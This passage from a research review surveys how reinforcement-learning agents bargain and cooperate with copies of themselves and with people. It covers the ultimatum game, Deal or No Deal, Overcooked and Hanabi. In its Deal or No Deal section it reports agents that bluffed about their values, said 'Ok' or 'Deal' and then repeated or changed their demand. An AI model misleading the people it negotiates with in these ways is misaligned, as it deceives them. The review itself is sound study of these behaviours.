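These agents came close to the subgame-perfect outcome because the responder learned about each offer separately. Refusing an offer of 3 always earns 0. Once the responder has accepted such an offer, even by accident, it learns that accepting earns 3, and from then on it refuses only when it explores. The proposer also explores, so it keeps making low offers.

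Zhong and colleagues then let both agents remember the previous round, and the proposer settled on offering 55 or 56 out of 100. The researchers could not explain why offers settled there instead of at 50. Part of the reason may be that they programmed the responder to refuse any offer lower than one it had accepted in the previous round. People rarely offer more than half, and refusals stop once these agents settle, so the result resembles human play only in that offers are far above the minimum. It does show how much the outcome depends on what an agent can observe, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) say of such simulations generally in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*.

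Each agent in de Jong, Uyttendaele and Tuyls (2008), *Learning to Reach Agreement in a Continuous Ultimatum Game*, chose an amount between 0 and 10 that served as both its offer and the minimum it would accept. The agents were learning automata, which draw their actions from a bell curve. Each agent compared what it earned using the centre of the curve with what it earned using a random draw, then moved the centre toward whichever earned more. If both amounts failed, the proposer raised its number and the responder lowered its own.

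Half of the learners started near 4.5 and half near zero. When they played only with each other, they drifted down to an average of about 0.01. De Jong and colleagues call this an artefact of the learning method, which adjusts downward more easily than upward. About 37 per cent of offers still failed, but only because the agents' numbers differed by tiny amounts, so these failures have little in common with a person rejecting an insulting share.

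De Jong and colleagues then added fixed agents, which always offered 4.5 and refused anything lower, as stand-ins for people. In a population of 50, making 30 per cent of the agents fixed raised the average strategy to only 2.87. When agents could drop a partner whose offers were too low and link to one of that partner's neighbours instead, the average rose to 4.45. In a population of 100 with this option, making just 10 per cent of the agents fixed brought the learners close to 4.5.

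When fixed agents made up at least 30 per cent of the population and agents could change partners, between 81 and 97 per cent of offers succeeded. People reach agreement in roughly 80 to 90 per cent of games, so both the offers and the overall rate of refusal look fairly human. But the designers chose the figure of 4.5, and the learning agents only adapted to it.

### When a refusal changes the next offer

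A responder can gain from refusing if the proposer will react to the refusal later. *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) studies a game in which the players take turns making offers. The ultimatum game is the one-round version of this game. Chang trained one neural network to make offers and another to decide whether to accept them. They bargained over three items at once, the value of a deal shrank by 5 per cent per round, and both received −1 if they never agreed.

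At first the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered, and the offering network kept most of the value. Later in training, the accepting network began to let the talks fail. Both networks' rewards fell to −1, after which the offering network made fairer offers. The threat to walk away is not credible in the game-theoretic sense, but it can work in training because the offering network plays the same partner over thousands of games and adjusts to its refusals.

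Chang also ran a simpler version with only two possible offers, an even split and a 90–10 split. When the pie shrank by 10 per cent per round, the agents learned to finish early, and the player who moved second gradually got more. Delay is a threat in that game because it costs both sides money. When the pie grew by 30 per cent per round, the agents waited almost 20 rounds, and 53 per cent of the final offers were even splits. Chang tested only one set of preferences over the three items. The study also did not compare the agents' refusals with those of people, so any resemblance it shows to human play is limited to the offers.

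Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, found that fair splits can emerge in the ultimatum game itself if the same two players meet again and again. Their agents used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q, of how much each action is worth in each situation. After an action that earns π, the agent updates its estimate:

Q ← (1 − α)Q + α(π + γ × the best Q in the next situation)

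The learning rate α sets how quickly new results replace old ones. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, so it differs from the shrinking pie in Chang's game.

In the main simulations, a proposer could offer 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the pie, and a responder chose the minimum it would accept from the same three figures. Both could see the previous round's choices. When agents forgot slowly (small α) and gave a lot of weight to future rewards (large γ), nearly all offers and minimums were 50 per cent. Agents that either forgot quickly or gave little weight to future rewards typically settled on 30 per cent, while agents that did both behaved more erratically.

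A simplified calculation shows why the future matters. With a pie of 10, a responder who accepts 3 in every round gets a stream of rewards worth

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ)

If the responder refuses once and then receives 5 in every later round, its discounted payoff is 5γ/(1 − γ). This is better than accepting 3 every round if 5γ is more than 3, or γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.9, refusing is worth 45 and accepting is worth 30, so the responder could refuse for up to four rounds and still come out ahead. This calculation ignores the chance that the proposer never gives in, but its threshold is close to the simulation results, in which fair and low splits were about equally common when γ was 0.6 and α was 0.12.

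The same reasoning explains why the size of the low offer mattered. If the low offer is 1, an agent gains by holding out whenever γ is above 0.2, but if it is 4.5, γ must be above 0.9. With γ fixed at 0.9, agents chose the even split almost always when the alternative was 10 per cent, about 80 per cent of the time when it was 25 per cent, and about half the time when it was 45 per cent.

Switching roles made little difference. Fair splits emerged whether the players took turns proposing, drew their roles at random or kept the same roles throughout. They also emerged among 50 players arranged in a ring, each playing with two neighbours.

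Zheng and colleagues argue that their agents match people in refusals too, since responders would refuse offers below 20 per cent about 80 per cent of the time. That figure is how often a responder's minimum is higher than such an offer. Once play settles, responders accept almost every offer they actually receive. The agents also faced the same partner for around 100 million rounds, while people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. A Q-learner playing only once would gain nothing by refusing. The simulations may therefore help explain how people form a habit of refusing in repeated dealings, but they do not show why people still refuse in a one-off game.

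### Making offers to people

An agent's success with human responders depends on how often they accept each offer, whatever its copies did in training. Here is an illustration with a pie of 10 and made-up acceptance rates:

| Offer | Chance of acceptance | Proposer keeps if accepted | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9 | 1.80 |
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 75% | 7 | 5.25 |
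| 4 | 95% | 6 | 5.70 |
| 5 | 100% | 5 | 5.00 |

An agent that learned to offer 1 earns 9 when it plays its copies, which always accept, but 1.8 when it plays these people. The best response is to offer 4, which earns more than three times as much. An agent that learned to split the pie evenly earns only 0.7 less than the best response, even if it learned to do so for reasons unrelated to human ideas of fairness. Offering 1 would be the best choice only if more than 63 per cent of people accepted it, with the other acceptance rates unchanged.

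The proposer can learn the best response by training against responders who behave like people. Zhong and colleagues trained a proposer against responders that followed preset rules. When the responder refused anything below 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40, and it adapted when they changed the threshold. When the threshold rotated between 40, 50 and 60, the proposer settled on 60, which is the best response if it cannot track the rotation. An offer of 60 is always accepted and leaves the proposer 40. An offer of 50 is accepted two times in three and earns 33 on average, while an offer of 40 is accepted one time in three and earns 20 on average.

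Agents learn such lessons more slowly from real people. With the acceptance rates in the table, an agent would soon learn that offering 1 is a mistake. Learning whether an offer of 3 or 4 earns more is much harder, because their average earnings differ by only 0.45 and individual results vary widely. The agent would need over 200 games at each offer before that difference was twice its standard error.

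A responder agent that accepts every offer does well with people at first, because they usually offer around 40 per cent anyway. An agent that had learned to insist on half would refuse many of these offers and earn less. This changes if proposers can find out how little a responder will take. Akdeniz and van Veelen analyse a model in which proposers sometimes have this information. In that model, a responder known to accept low offers receives lower ones, so a responder who is ready to refuse can earn more.

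## Deal or No Deal: dividing items with human partners

In Deal or No Deal, two players divide a few books, hats and balls, rather than a sum of money as in the ultimatum game. The players value the items differently, so a good split can leave both well off. In most versions they have to find that split by chatting, so an agent can fail with people by asking for too much or by not making itself understood.

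Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) at Facebook introduced the game in *Deal or No Deal?*. Each game has five to seven items, and each player sees only their own values for the items, which always total 10 for the whole pool. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so the two cannot both score 10. The players exchange messages until one declares a deal, and each then separately records the division they think they agreed on. Both score 0 if their records differ or if they give up, which they may do after ten turns.

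One game between an agent and a person had one book, one hat and three balls. For the agent, the book was worth 6, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. For the person, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. Here are four of the possible divisions:

| Agent gets | Person gets | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, hat | Three balls | 10 | 6 |
| Book | Hat, three balls | 6 | 7 |
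| Hat | Book, three balls | 4 | 9 |
| Book, hat, one ball | Two balls | 10 | 4 |

The 10–4 division wastes points, because the agent keeps a ball that only the person values. The other three are Pareto-optimal. The Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two scores, is 10–6, while someone who cares about equality might prefer 6–7. Neither player can work this out at the start, because neither knows the other's values.

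The agent offered the balls in exchange for everything else, and the person refused and asked for the book. The agent answered "Ok" but then repeated its original demand. The person gave in, and the agent got its 10 points.

### Imitation, then bargaining for points

Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues between people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. The pairs agreed in 80.1 per cent of games, and players averaged 6.0 points each. The researchers then trained small recurrent neural networks to imitate the players by predicting what someone with given item values would write next. The networks wrote fluent English but compromised too readily.

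To make it a better bargainer, they let one copy learn from its scores while its partner, a second copy, stayed fixed. After each simulated dialogue, every word the learner had written received a credit of

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

where r is the learner's score, μ its running average score, T the length of the dialogue and t the position of the word. Words with positive credit became more likely and words with negative credit less likely. The researchers set γ to 0.95, so words near the end counted most. If the learner scored 8 when its average was 6, a word ten places from the end received 0.95¹⁰ × 2, or about 1.2.

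The researchers also had the agent plan before each message. It drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five endings of the dialogue for each, and sent the one with the highest expected score. In the table, each pair of scores lists the agent's points first, and failed games count as zero.

| Agent | Scores with the imitation policy | Agreement | Scores with people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
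| Imitation only | 5.4, 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7, 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1, 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3, 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Planning | 7.3, 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2, 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Both | 8.3, 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6, 4.2 | 57.2% |

Each change that raised the agent's score with the imitation policy made it reach agreement with people less often. With both changes, the agent scored almost twice as high with the imitation policy as with people, and the combined score of agent and person fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

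In completed deals with people, the policy trained with reinforcement learning averaged 6.4 points and the imitation policy averaged 6.2. When failed games count as zero, the reinforcement learning policy did worse, averaging 4.3 points against 4.7. Lewis and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation therefore holds for completed deals but not for all games. Only planning without reinforcement learning raised the overall score.

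Agents learned to rephrase the same demand turn after turn because their simulated partner, an imitation policy used as a model of people, conceded much more easily than people do. This tactic was close to a best response to that policy, but it didn't work on people.

These walk-outs resemble refusals in the ultimatum game, but they are weaker evidence that people will give up money to reject an unfair deal. Lewis and colleagues paid workers 15 cents per dialogue when collecting the dialogues, plus 5 cents for a maximal score, so a worker who rejected a 6-point deal lost no money. If the later tests paid the same way, workers may have left slow negotiations simply to save time. The agent with both changes was also irritating. It often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, probably because these phrases tend to come just before a deal in the human dialogues.

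The agents also learned to bluff. One agent that valued only the hats first demanded both the hats and the books, then gave up the books as if this were a sacrifice. It scored 10 points and the person scored 6. Nobody had programmed this tactic, and the people in the dataset were generally honest. Bluffing works in this game because players can't see each other's values.

### Keeping the language human

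Agents that learn together can develop a private language even if they start from English. Lewis and colleagues found that when both copies learned, their messages drifted away from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. They also made one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

Lewis and colleagues measured the remaining drift by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between as it predicts each next word of a human message. Perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, so the precautions seem to have worked. They add that some of the rise may come from different decisions about what to say rather than worse English.

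An agent can also stay close to human language by sending dull messages. For this reason, *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which used the same dialogues, scored agents on the diversity of their messages as well as on perplexity, points and agreement. An agent that repeats the same bland concession may reach many deals without having learned to negotiate.

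### A training partner that holds out

A fixed partner keeps the language stable but never learns to refuse bad offers. In *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023) trace this problem to the data. About 80 per cent of the human dialogues end in a deal, so a policy that imitates them tends to agree to almost anything. In one of their examples, the imitation policy accepted two books that were worth nothing to it and scored 0, while the learner scored 8.

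An agent trained with such a partner rarely learns that a demand can fail. When Chawla and colleagues paired the standard agent with a copy of itself, both kept repeating what they wanted, and each averaged 1.07 points. Each averaged 6.23 points in the games that ended in a deal, so only about one game in six can have ended that way.

The researchers varied the reward and the training partner. The selfish reward was the agent's own score, x. The fair reward was a version of Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-averse utility that penalises any gap between x and the partner's score, y:

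U = x − 0.75 × |x − y|

With this reward, a 7–7 deal is worth 7 to the agent and an 8–0 deal only 2. A 10–6 deal is also worth 7, so the agent still has some reason to look for trades that raise the total.

Each agent trained with the imitation policy, a selfish agent or a fair agent. The selfish and fair partners had themselves trained with the imitation policy. Both sides scored 0 if a dialogue reached 20 messages without a deal. Each of the six resulting agents then negotiated with about 100 people, who rated their satisfaction with the outcome from 1 to 5.

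| Agent's reward | Training partner | Person's points | Agent's points | Joint points | No deal | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Imitation | 5.72 | 5.99 | 11.71 | 5.2% | 4.24 |
| Fair | Fair | 5.87 | 6.04 | 11.91 | 6.0% | 4.33 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.59 | 5.80 | 11.39 | 5.2% | 4.23 |
| Selfish | Imitation | 4.70 | 5.58 | 10.28 | 19.8% | 3.63 |
| Selfish | Fair | 4.59 | 5.20 | 9.79 | 24.4% | 3.49 |
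| Selfish | Selfish | 6.18 | 5.90 | 12.09 | 9.7% | 3.96 |

The fair reward gave people more, and the agents' own scores did not differ significantly. Selfish agents averaged 6.79 points in completed deals, against 6.28 for fair agents, but they lost this advantage in the games that ended without a deal.

A selfish agent trained with a selfish partner did about as well as the fair agents. Because its partner would not give in, it learned that asking for too much would earn it zero points, and got better at finding trades. In one game, the person valued only the book, at 10 points. The agent first asked for the book and the ball, then asked for the ball and two hats instead. The agent scored 7 and the person scored 10.

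This agent's reward did not favour fairness. It learned to compromise because it lost points when its partner refused a deal, as a proposer does in the ultimatum game. People still liked it a little less than the fair agents, rating it 3.50 out of 5, compared with 3.79 to 3.87 for the fair agents. The participants were all native English speakers from the United States, and people elsewhere may be more or less willing to walk away.

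Chawla and colleagues suspect that practice with a variety of partners would work even better. They tried to train such an agent, but learning became unstable when the partner was not fixed, as Lewis and colleagues had found.

### Training against a population

Li, Lanctot and colleagues (2023), most of them at Google DeepMind, avoided the language problem by using a version of the game without dialogue. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning*, the players take turns proposing a division from a menu, up to five times each, and a deal takes effect when one accepts the other's proposal. The agents trained without any human data.

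One of them, a deep Q-network or DQN, learned by ordinary self-play. It uses Q-learning, like some of the ultimatum-game agents, but a neural network makes the estimates. The other four agents came from a population method called policy-space response oracles, which works as follows:

1. Each side of the game starts with a pool of one policy, which may simply act at random.
2. Every policy in one pool plays every policy in the other, and the average scores go into a table.
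3. A rule turns the table into a mixture, meaning a probability for each policy in the pool.
4. Each side trains a new policy to do as well as it can against opponents drawn from the mixture, adds it to its pool, and returns to step 2.

The new policies plan ahead. Before each move, the agent guesses the other player's hidden values, simulates how the bargaining might continue, and picks the most promising action. It also estimates which kind of opponent it is facing. Suppose two policies in the pool are equally likely at first, and one makes a certain offer 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. After seeing that offer, the agent puts the chance that it is facing the first policy at 80 per cent.

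Li and colleagues trained over 100 agents with different planning goals and mixture rules, let them play each other, and chose the two most competitive, the most cooperative and the fairest. The cooperative and fair agents both planned to maximise the product of the two players' scores, as in the Nash bargaining solution.

In the main experiment, 129 people played 547 games against the five agents, playing each agent once where possible. They earned 10 cents per point, so giving up a deal cost them money. The combined figure in the table is the average of the two players' scores.

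| Agent | Person's points | Agent's points | Combined | Agent's points with its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play DQN | 5.86 | 6.50 | 6.18 | 4.85 |
| Competitive 1 | 5.14 | 5.49 | 5.30 | 4.97 |
| Competitive 2 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 5.76 | 5.04 |
| Cooperative | 6.71 | 6.17 | 6.44 | 6.67 |
| Fair | 7.39 | 5.98 | 6.69 | 6.52 |

A separate group of people who played each other averaged 6.93 points. Only the fair agent's combined score was statistically compatible with that figure.

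The DQN earned the most for itself, but its lead over the cooperative and fair agents was within the margin of error. The difference was clearer for people, who scored about 1.5 points less with the DQN than with the fair agent, and about 1.1 points less than with another person. The DQN also did much better with people than with its own copies, so it had not learned a code that only its copies understood. It bargained hard, and people conceded more than its copies did.

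Population training alone did not make an agent a good partner. The two competitive agents also used it, and both had lower combined scores with people than the DQN. Competitive 1 had the lowest combined score, even though its planning goal included a penalty for unequal scores. The goal of maximising the product of the scores seems to have mattered more, but the agents differed in several ways, and Li and colleagues picked them for the same qualities they later showed with people.

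People reached agreement in 96.2 per cent of games with agents and 99.8 per cent of games with other people. These figures exclude games that exceeded a 120-second limit, which made up 15.2 per cent of games with agents and 6.3 per cent of games between people. If those games count as failures, agreement falls to about 82 per cent with agents and 93 per cent between people. Stubbornness may have caused some of the timeouts, but the agents also waited about 10 seconds before each move to seem human, which alone could use up much of the time.

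### Self-play with a language model

The main result in favour of self-play comes from Liao, Tomlin and Klein's *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024). They trained GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model already dated by then, and gave it only the rules of the game, with no sample dialogues. The players chat, then each privately submits the items they claim. If the claims do not add up exactly to the pool of items, both score 0.

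Liao and colleagues changed how far the players' interests coincide by setting a single number, λ. If a player's items are worth X to that player and the other's items are worth Y to the other, the player's reward is

X + λY

With λ = 0, this is the original, semi-competitive game. With λ = 1, both players receive the total, so the game is fully cooperative. With λ = −1, it is strictly competitive, or zero-sum. A division worth 10 and 6 would give rewards of 10 and 6 in the original game, 16 each in the cooperative game, and 4 and −4 in the strictly competitive one.

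In each round of training, two copies of the model played 500 games. The researchers kept the dialogues in which a player scored above average, trained the model to imitate that player's side, and repeated the process up to ten times. They then tested the model with crowdworkers, who earned most of their pay from points, and collected 1,175 dialogues.

| Game and partner | Score before | Score after | Agreement before | Agreement after |
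|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, own copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
| Semi-competitive, person | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, own copy | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, person | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

The score of 11.6 with people is a peak. Scores in the cooperative game began to fall before the tenth round, and Liao and colleagues measured agreement after that round.

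These gains are large, and people shared in them because neither side scores without a deal. But the model still reached agreement less often with people than with copies of itself, by 20 percentage points in the semi-competitive game and 27 in the cooperative one. Greed cannot explain the gap in the cooperative game, because both players want the same thing. Messages in that game grew much longer during training, and some people submitted the wrong claim because they did not read to the end. The trained copies often told each other their exact values, so the model would have had to guess the values of a person who did not do the same.

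About 98 per cent of the cooperative deals between copies of the model were Pareto-optimal, compared with only about 59 per cent of those with people.

Results were worst in the strictly competitive game. Copies of the model learned to agree with each other more often, but in early tests with people, about 95 per cent of games ended without a deal. The model had learned to submit the other player's items instead of its own. Suppose two players agree that one gets two of three books and the other gets one. If both submit the other's share, the claims still add up to three and the deal succeeds. If only the model does so, both players claim two books or both claim one, and the deal fails.

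This is a clear case of an arbitrary convention that works only between copies of the same model. It does not contradict the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games. A failed deal is worth 0 in this version, which is also the most that either player can guarantee, so an agent that never agrees with anyone still gets its guaranteed value. Liao and colleagues attribute the convention to the training data, in which successful games were so rare that the few with an accidental mix-up strongly influenced what the model learned next.

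### Why self-play helped one model and hurt another

Much of the contrast with the 2017 results comes from the starting point. Before any reinforcement learning, the imitation policy of Lewis and colleagues agreed with people in 76.5 per cent of games and averaged 4.7 points. GPT-3.5 rose from 13.3 per cent and 0.8 points to 76.5 per cent and 4.9 points after ten rounds of self-play. The participants, pay and interface differed, so the match is partly a coincidence. But self-play seems to have brought GPT-3.5 roughly to where the older agents began, and those agents then agreed with people less often as they learned to demand more.

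GPT-3.5 mostly learned to follow the rules. At first it invented items, contradicted its own item values and submitted claims that did not match the deal it had just agreed. The share of inconsistent messages fell from 27 to 6 per cent in the semi-competitive game and from 24 to 4 per cent in the cooperative one. Lewis and colleagues had seen agents learn to deceive, but this model became more accurate, presumably because its false statements had been mistakes that lost it deals.

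The model did not become a noticeably better bargainer with people. Dividing its average score by the agreement rate gives about 6.0 points per deal before training and 6.4 after. Around two thirds of its deals with people in the semi-competitive game were Pareto-optimal, both before and after. Liao and colleagues confirm this by correlating scores with training rounds. Scores with people rose over the rounds, but the trend disappeared when they excluded games without a deal.

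The model improved about as much from a small amount of human data. When Liao and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 300 of the original human dialogues, its score with people rose to 4.8, and two rounds of self-play then raised it to 5.7. Further training was less reliable. In a similar experiment that began with dialogues written by GPT-4, the score with people reached 5.8 after two rounds and dropped to 3.6 after the third.

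The reward and the partner also mattered. The older learner faced a fixed partner that rewarded stubbornness, whereas the two copies of GPT-3.5 changed together. If both copies became stubborn, they scored 0, and the researchers discarded the game. In the cooperative version, a player had no reason to hold out.

GPT-3.5 also kept writing readable English without any human dialogues to prevent drift, although its vocabulary shrank in the semi-competitive game. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for serious drift, or that a model trained on text by many writers already behaves somewhat like a population of partners. If the first explanation is right, longer training could still cause serious drift.

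Agreement rates also depend on how players finalize a deal. In the chat versions of Lewis and of Liao, two players who want the same deal can still score 0 if what they write down doesn't match. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains an agent on a version in which one player makes a formal proposal and the other formally accepts it, so this mismatch can't occur. The instructions for this version also tell both players to share their preferences first, so an agent has less need to learn for itself that openness helps.

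### Newer agents and new partners

More recent work lets both sides learn without the instability of the earlier attempts. In *IB-RL*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained two language models together on Deal or No Deal. Each model had its own reward and updates, and in 30 per cent of the training games one of them faced an earlier version of its partner. The researchers compared these models with others trained against a fixed partner. The table gives the agreement rates for Qwen-3.5-9B, the larger of the two model sizes they used. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are stronger models from other companies.

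| Training partner | Agreement with that partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 79.4% | 59.6% | 56.3% |
| Fixed DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 88.4% | 86.4% | 46.2% |
| A model that learns too | 97.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 71.9% |

Agents trained with a fixed partner again did poorly with copies of themselves, as the selfish agents of Chawla and colleagues had. Joint training improved results with every partner in the table, but the jointly trained model still failed to agree with its own copy in more than a quarter of games. At the smaller model size, two models trained together reached agreement in only 51.7 per cent of games. The partners in these tests were all language models, which may keep negotiating with an agent that won't compromise for longer than people would.

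Hua, Huang and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2026) argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that assistant models are too agreeable to bargain on someone's behalf, because they reveal private information and back down at the first sign of resistance. The team trained a small model on Deal or No Deal and five other tasks, and it matched or beat much larger GPT-5 models on points. After training, 78 per cent of its opening offers as a buyer were below its target price, up from 3 per cent.

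That may be a real improvement for the person it represents, but the 2017 agents also scored much higher before they negotiated with people, when the most demanding of them averaged 8.3 points. *PieArena* (2026) could reveal such a gap in newer agents because it compares pairs of people, pairs of copies of the same model, and people facing a model in job-offer and property negotiations.

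## Hanabi and Overcooked: trained partners and human teammates

In Hanabi and Overcooked, as in the cooperative version of Deal or No Deal, both players receive the same score. Greed therefore cannot explain why an agent plays well with a copy of itself and badly with a person.

Overcooked is a video game that researchers have simplified into a test of teamwork. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points. The cooks get in each other's way, so they have to settle who does what and which way to walk around the kitchen.

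Hanabi is a card game with five colours and cards numbered 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour, starting from 1, and scores a point for each card it adds, up to 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match it. Players may not communicate in any other way. The game ends if the team misplays three cards.

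### Self-play agents in a shared kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* why self-play should work less well in cooperative games than in chess. A self-play agent chooses its moves as if its partner will play as well as it does. In a zero-sum game, a human mistake can only help the agent. In their cooperative example, the agent makes a move that would earn 8 points if the person played well, but the person chooses the wrong branch and both get 1.

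The researchers compared three kinds of agent: one trained by self-play, one trained in a population of three agents, and one trained with an imitation policy as its partner. They built the imitation policy from half of the roughly 16 recorded games between people in each kitchen, and used the other half to build a separate test partner.

Sixty people then played in five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation policy earned more than the other two in three kitchens and about as much as the better of them in the rest. Its lead over self-play was statistically significant (p = 0.01) but modest. The reported statistics imply that the type of agent explained 5 or 6 per cent of the variation in reward that remained after allowing for the kitchen and the player's position. Carroll and colleagues left out 41 games, many because the person seemed to be testing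 the agent's limits instead of cooking. With the uncooperative games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

The reported failures in Overcooked look like clashes of convention. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents expected both cooks to circulate in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited for the person to collect soup from it while the person was filling the other.

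The gap was larger when the partner was an imitation policy instead of a person, probably because people learned to work around the agent. A person who knows the agent always takes the same route can stay out of its way.

### A hint that only a copy can read

People have more trouble working around a convention in Hanabi, where they may not be able to tell what it is. Suppose a person's newest card is a playable red 1, their oldest is an unplayable yellow 4, and the agent hints "yellow". Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the newest card is playable. A copy of such an agent would play the red 1 and score. The person learns only that the oldest card is yellow, and may well play it by mistake.

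The code is useful to the two copies because it tells the partner what to do as well as which card is yellow. But the colour is arbitrary. Swapping yellow and green throughout the game would leave the rules unchanged, so another training run could just as easily give "green" that meaning. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found that one agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

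They trained 12 agents with each method and measured the damage by cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs play together. Some agents also learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, which encourages them to rely on facts about the cards.

| Training method | Score with training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
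| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The four methods score almost equally well with their training partners, but in cross-play, agents trained by ordinary self-play could hardly play with any other partner.

Other-play is a change to self-play that makes arbitrary codes useless during training. Hu and colleagues explain it with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, but a separately trained agent will probably have settled on another, so the two would score only 1/9, or about 0.11 points, on average. The tenth lever is the only one that both players can single out from the description of the game, and they score 0.9 if both choose it.

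Self-play looks for a pair of policies, π₁ and π₂, that maximises their joint score J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises

the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all relabellings φ

where a relabelling swaps things that are interchangeable under the rules, such as the nine identical levers or the five colours in Hanabi. In each training game, the partner's colours are shuffled relative to the agent's. If the agent hints "yellow" to mean "play your newest card", the partner may see the hint as "green" or "blue", so the code stops working and the agent drops it.

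Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. Teams with the other-play agent averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent for teams with the self-play agent. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three (p = 0.004).

The self-play agent in this trial played fairly well with agents that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training, averaging about 21 points, but it averaged only 9 with people. Good cross-play within one training method is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent will play with humans.

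Other-play removes only the conventions that stop working when labels such as colours are swapped. One other-play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That rule works however the colours are shuffled, but no newcomer would guess it. The method also needs a list of the game's symmetries, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that these are hard to compute. They got competitive results without the list by training a sequence of agents, each of which learns to play with the one before it.

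### Practice with many partners

An agent can also learn to cope with unfamiliar conventions by meeting many of them in training. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called fictitious co-play. The researchers first trained 32 self-play agents separately for Overcooked and saved each one at three stages: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. They then trained a new agent to do as well as it could with all 96 of these fixed partners, which differed in their conventions because they came from separate runs and in their skill because they were saved at different stages.

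With an imitation policy standing in for a person, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 dishes per game if the agent had trained with the less skilled partners as well as the finished agents, but only 4.7 if it had trained with the finished agents alone.

In the human trial, 114 people played 20 one-minute games each, with partners from every training method, and earned 10 cents per dish. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered the most dishes. The reported statistics imply a lead of about 0.8 standard deviations over teams with the self-play agent and about half a standard deviation over teams with an agent trained with an imitation policy. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each alternative, though only slightly over the imitation-trained agent (p = 0.047).

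Strouse and colleagues thus used no human data and still beat a method that did. This shows that varied practice can make up for a lack of human data in this game, but not that such data is worthless, because their imitation policy learned from only half of five human games per kitchen. Their agent also used the two pots almost equally, as people do, whereas the other agents strongly preferred one.

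A population of self-play agents still doesn't cover every kind of partner, because its members all have the same objective and may learn similar divisions of labour. In *PopGen* (2026), self-play agents paired with a partner that only plated and served soup put no onions in the pot, although the team could not score without them. Agents trained by fictitious co-play also did little when the partner had taken over plating. An agent trained with *PopGen*'s more varied population added about five onions per game.

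Training in varied kitchens also helps. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues suggested that self-play might work better with people if one agent had to learn many layouts, since it could not rely on habits suited to a single kitchen. Jha and colleagues later confirmed this, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners by training a population of self-play agents across many kitchens, then training a new agent with that population. The new agent also learned to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which requires it to anticipate its partner.

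In their trial, 73 people played in two kitchens with agents from six methods, none of which used human data. The new agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including fictitious co-play, even though all the others except Jha's had trained in those two kitchens. People also rated the new agent the most adaptable and the least frustrating.

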